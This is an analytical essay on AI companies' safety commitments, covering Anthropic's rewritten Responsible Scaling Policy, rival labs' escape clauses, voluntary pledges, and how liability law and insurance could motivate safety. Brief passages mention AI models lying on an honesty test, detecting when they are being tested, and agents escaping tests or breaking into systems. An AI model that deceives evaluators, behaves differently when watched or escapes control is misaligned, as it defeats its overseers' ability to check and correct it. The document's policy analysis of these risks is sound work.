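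The next safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic kept the Level 3 safeguards, which it had put in place by itself and "at reasonable costs", but dropped the part of the policy that might have halted its business, much as Vogel's account of corporate responsibility would predict.

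Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it hadn't made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a line, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the line for automating AI research. The company acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Nothing shows that the decision was wrong, but Anthropic was judging its own model under a policy that gave it a reason to pass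 the model.

### What replaced it

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are nearly the same for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and Anthropic promises to keep its Level 3 protections for them. They differ widely for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a powerful state could steal or misuse such a model, but its own plans are to do security research, keep detailed records of its AI development, and test its models' behavior. It says it can't guarantee more by acting alone.

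Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three such situations. The last row of the table follows from what the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
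|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
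| Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay |

A close race tests whether a safety practice can survive competition. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but it no longer promises one.

The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. A model could therefore be dangerous in other ways without triggering either promise to delay.

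Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of these goals, one of which required it only to start research projects on unconventional ways to secure its models.

The Risk Reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months may be more valuable. They must cover the riskiest models that Anthropic uses only internally as well as those it sells. If the company goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain that reasoning and compare itself with those competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must both approve the report.

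Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand one. In most cases, Anthropic chooses its own goals and judges its own progress.

### Would a lone pause have helped?

Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research.

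Suppose that each of four labs adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 4%. If one lab stops, the total falls to 3%. If it instead continues and discovers safety methods that halve every lab's risk, the total falls to 2%. Under these assumptions, continuing is safer than stopping if the lab's research would cut every lab's risk by more than a quarter.

Nobody knows the real figure, and a lab that wants to keep going has a strong incentive to guess high. The example also assumes that a lab that pauses can do no useful safety research, although it could still study its existing models. If all four labs reason the same way, none stops and the risk stays well above zero.

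Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable is unlikely to have the same effect if the company carries on. Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewritten policy fairly favorably, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

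Anthropic acknowledged in the February version, and again in the July version, that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So no careless competitor had yet forced it to choose between its promise and its competitive position, and it gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice. This makes the case weaker evidence about how competition affects safety practices, but it does show that the prospect of competition can be enough to make a company give up a safety promise.

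### A promise that others relied on

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic changed its promise to pause after other people had relied on it. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change before it had to, and doesn't argue that it should have paused merely because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws.

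Anthropic's defenders point out that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the 2024 exception was public. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Anthropic enjoyed the benefits of the promise for more than two years and withdrew it before keeping it would have been most expensive. In Klein and Leffler's model, reputation keeps a company honest only if the company would lose more by breaking a promise than by keeping it. A pause could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars. By breaking the promise, it mainly lost the trust of people who follow AI safety closely, few of whom are large customers. Mowshowitz now advises reading Anthropic's "commitments" as statements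 of what it intends to do.

### Other labs' escape clauses

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

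Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the danger. If a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't uniquely enable it.

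A clause that lets a lab relax its safeguards when a rival does is reasonable for each company, since a safeguard against biological weapons achieves little if terrorists can get the same help from another chatbot. But if every lab has such a clause, the least careful lab can weaken all the others' promises by releasing a single model. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the careless lab only limits the damage, since OpenAI could lower its safeguards a long way and still meet that condition.

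A clause that depends on what rivals do can also raise standards. Under Appendix A, competitors with strong safeguards can oblige Anthropic to match them. But this requires strong evidence of what every relevant competitor is doing, and labs keep many of their security measures secret. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

### Did the first policy start a race to the top?

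Anthropic believes it partly succeeded in encouraging other companies to adopt safety measures like its own. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies also introduced filters to block questions about biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

Anthropic shares the credit for these safety policies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, were already developing the idea, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help. Governments also pressed for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks.

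The method of linking safeguards to test results spread more easily than strict limits did. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it could release a model that lied up to half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Several labs said they would stop work in some circumstances, but they attached conditions like those of OpenAI and Meta. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, thought other companies had adopted the substance of the idea only to a limited extent.

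Lawmakers then copied the method too. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. This may be the policy's most lasting achievement, because a competitor can't win business by dropping something the law requires of everyone. But these laws let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a separate document showing how they comply. OpenAI notes that its voluntary framework goes beyond the legal requirements, and it could still drop those extra practices.

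Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so weaker standards can spread the same way stronger ones did. Williams and Freund worry that some companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like its Risk Reports in return.

Customers and investors did not visibly object to the rewrite. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, and in November investors bought its shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The rewrite's effect can't be separated from that of the dispute with the Pentagon, which became front-page news the same week. Still, people rushed to download Claude days after Anthropic had dropped its best-known safety promise, though probably few of them knew the promise existed.

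### How well did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find dangerous behavior, sharing information about risks, and protecting the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

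In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 specific items, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave one point per item if these showed that the company had done what it promised, and none otherwise. This made 480 judgments in all.

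The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organization that the largest AI companies had set up, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study shows that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept many of the promises, because the White House had created no way to check. A company risks little damage to its reputation by breaking a promise that nobody can check. A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models of their own, and Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study.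 A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything either, because the company might have taken the same steps without it.

OpenAI's promise to its safety researchers was easier to check. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Members of the team told Fortune the next year that they had never received anything close to that amount, and by then OpenAI had disbanded the team. Labs compete most fiercely for computing power, so keeping this promise would have required an unusually large sacrifice.

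### Calls for a common pace

Semafor reported that by early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no AI company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Williams and Freund replied that if Anthropic believed this, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

More than 1,100 industry employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

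Amodei gave details of the proposed law in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require labs to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing, and have evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

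A lab might welcome a rule requiring a waiting period even if it wouldn't wait alone, because it loses ground only if its competitors carry on. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort.

So far the companies have accepted much milder, voluntary commitments. On September 29 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

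The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, by giving outsiders a role in checking what the companies do. How much these checks achieve will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether their findings become public. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could leave if a competitor gained an advantage by staying out.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that established companies want rules that newcomers can't afford. The worry is fair because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, a lab earning as much as Anthropic did in the third quarter would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

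Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the most powerful models, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. That protects most start-ups, but a new company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to meet the full cost as soon as its models became good enough to compete. Exempting that company would recreate the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise, because the careful labs would again face a rival that was free to do less.

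## Could courts and insurers make it pay to prevent an AI catastrophe?

A law that sets the same pace for every lab may be years away, but American courts can already make a lab pay for harm it has done. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue for that year, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The authors didn't have to be Anthropic's customers to sue.

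### Lawsuits over chatbots

Courts have also begun to hear cases about deaths linked to chatbots. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, along with Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech.

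That November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they didn't disclose.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. But it introduced parental controls about five weeks after the suit. Seven more suits followed in November. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The estate's claim is for harm to a third party, since her son was the one using ChatGPT.

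The lawsuits may not be the only reason for these changes. The companies were also facing terrible publicity, a federal inquiry into companion chatbots, and a new California law. The families also had two advantages that victims of a catastrophe might lack: chat logs of the product's messages, and defendants that could afford to pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to prevent an accident that does $100,000 of damage than one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

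Even a huge company has this problem if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose an AI company worth $1.5 trillion could reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society. But the company can lose no more than the $1.5 trillion it is worth, so the precaution is worth at most $1.5 billion to the company. If it costs $5 billion, the company won't buy it.

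Courts may not deserve credit even for the $1.5 billion. If the disaster would ruin the company anyway, by wrecking the economy or killing its customers, the threat of damages gives the company no extra reason to prevent it.

Competition can make the problem worse. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also care whether their company survives. If damages are the main threat to its survival, the company may take more care than society needs, but if the main threat is poor profits, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. A lab that thinks it would go out of business if it fell behind therefore has another reason to skimp on safety.

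Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the lab's precaution would lower the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%. Under strict liability, the lab pays whenever disaster strikes, so the precaution saves it 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion. Under negligence, a lab that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the full 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, which is enough for the lab to buy it.

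This works only if the lab can predict what a court would consider reasonable care, and experts don't yet agree on what that means for a model that might escape human control. A lab that took reasonable care would also pay nothing for any harm its models still caused, so it might build risky models too readily.

### Would insurance help?

The usual remedy is to make companies buy insurance. A company that can't pay for a disaster can usually afford a yearly premium, and if the premium depends on its precautions, the company has a reason to take them. Few such companies would buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium insuring losses they would never have to bear.

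Trout cites evidence that requiring financial cover can work. Judson Boomhower found that when Texas required oil and gas producers to have financial cover for environmental damage, small producers' environmental record improved substantially and their output fell, while most large producers were unaffected.

The arithmetic is similar for AI. If the law made the $1.5 trillion lab buy $50 billion of cover, the precaution would cut its premium by about $50 million. That would raise the precaution's value to the lab from $1.5 billion to $1.55 billion, still far below its $5 billion cost. But for a start-up worth $2 billion that could cause a $50 billion disaster, full cover would raise the value of a similar precaution from $2 million to $50 million. The requirement might also put the start-up out of business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*,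 warns that such rules can wrongly exclude companies with few assets.

For the largest labs, then, an insurer's inspections would matter more than its prices. Insurers can refuse to cover a careless client, enforce a safety code or pay for research, as car insurers did when they set up their crash-testing institute. Trout points out that a few insurers can cooperate on such work more easily than millions of drivers.

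Trout also calls such cooperation the exception. Elsewhere insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. After a data breach, for example, cyber insurers often bring in lawyers who discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the report. That protects the client in court but makes it harder for anyone to learn from the breach.

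In Shavell's model, companies with compulsory full insurance take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care, and none if they can't. The second case is a serious worry for AI, because AI systems increasingly detect when they are being tested, so test results may not show insurers how careful a company has been.

Trout nevertheless thinks insurers could do a lot of good in AI, mainly by reducing the risk of catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout doesn't expect this without a law, and proposes one that would require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine errors. A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover them all. A lab couldn't meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that the lab owns and that covers only the lab itself.

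A mutual insurer would give each lab a reason to check on its rivals, since one lab's disaster would cost all of them money. But the labs would also own the body that inspects them, and might prefer it to be lenient. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from more demand for such insurance, although it didn't fund the research.

Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies. They fear that a fault in one popular model could hit thousands of clients at once, because insurance relies on most clients not having an accident in the same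 year.

Nolan quotes a similar warning from Anthropic to investors, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The broker Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $735 billion in mid-2025. That is roughly 7% of $10 trillion, and reinsurers also need that capital to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

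### How America insures nuclear power

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only a small part of what an accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now works like this:

1. The operator of each nuclear site buys $500 million of private insurance.
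2. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, no matter whose reactor failed. With about 95 reactors, this would raise nearly $16 billion.
3. The operators owe nothing beyond that total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to help the remaining victims.

At first the government promised to pay much of the bill. Trout credits this promise with drawing private insurers into the market. Congress later replaced it with the operators' shared payments because it worried that companies expecting a bailout would be careless.

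The shared payments give every operator an interest in its neighbors' safety, but they don't reward careful operators, who owe as much per reactor as careless ones. The industry partly makes up for this with private inspectors, whom it has funded since Three Mile Island. A mutual that insures the plants themselves considers the inspectors' evaluations when it sets premiums, which is close to what Trout wants for AI. The federal government also licenses and inspects every reactor, so insurance isn't the only reason for the industry's good safety record.

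The weak point is the $16 billion cap, because an accident in America like the 2011 Fukushima disaster could cost many times more. Japan's government has put the cost of that disaster, including dismantling the plant, at about 23 trillion yen, or roughly $150 billion.

A cap would be worse still for AI. Suppose five labs each promised $20 billion toward any disaster and owed nothing more. Their $100 billion would cover 1% of a $10 trillion loss. Each lab would risk $20 billion in damages instead of $1.5 trillion, so the precaution would be worth only $20 million to it. The nuclear industry got its cap because companies hesitated to build reactors. AI labs are already spending enormous sums to build models without a cap, so lawmakers could copy the shared payments and leave out the cap.

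### Proposals to close the gap

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. According to its summary of the bill, companies couldn't use forced arbitration or liability waivers to avoid paying. This would make it much easier for victims to win, but it wouldn't give a company more money to pay them. For the largest disasters, strict liability may even encourage less care than a well-run negligence rule.

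Critics usually object that strict liability would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI answers that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete, because developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. If an AI system helps to cure a disease, most of the gain goes to the patients. A company that has to pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit might abandon a system that does more good than harm.

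In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using punitive damages to charge companies for near misses. For example, an AI agent might escape from a test and do $50 million of damage, and a court might find that such escapes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If the company could pay at most $1.5 trillion of that, $8.5 trillion would go unpaid. The court would add a thousandth of the unpaid part, $8.5 billion, to the $50 million. The company could afford this, and if it expected to pay as much after every such escape, it would have roughly the incentive that the judgment-proof problem takes away.

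Near misses have already happened, including the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. The main objection is that a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and small changes in the estimate would change the amount owed by billions of dollars.

American constitutional law is another obstacle, because it limits punitive damages and $8.5 billion is 170 times the actual damage. The Supreme Court upheld an award of 526 times the actual damage in 1993, partly because the plaintiff could have lost far more. But in 2007 it ruled that juries can't punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it, so lawmakers might have to turn the charge into a fine.

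Congress has begun to consider liability for AI too. By October, Representative Lori Trahan had drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, which three House members released as a discussion draft in early December, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If an escaped agent broke into a business's computers, that business would be an obvious claimant.

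The objection to rules like this is that a developer could owe damages for behavior it couldn't foresee, so it might hold back useful agents. The rules also wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem, since a lab still couldn't pay more than it owned.

But the draft combines damages with direct regulation. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the aim was to ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". The draft would put government evaluators inside the labs and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. Powers like these work even if the company could never pay for the disaster. Shavell included direct regulation among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, but warned that it is only as good as the regulator's ability to write suitable rules. The draft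 has one Republican sponsor. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.
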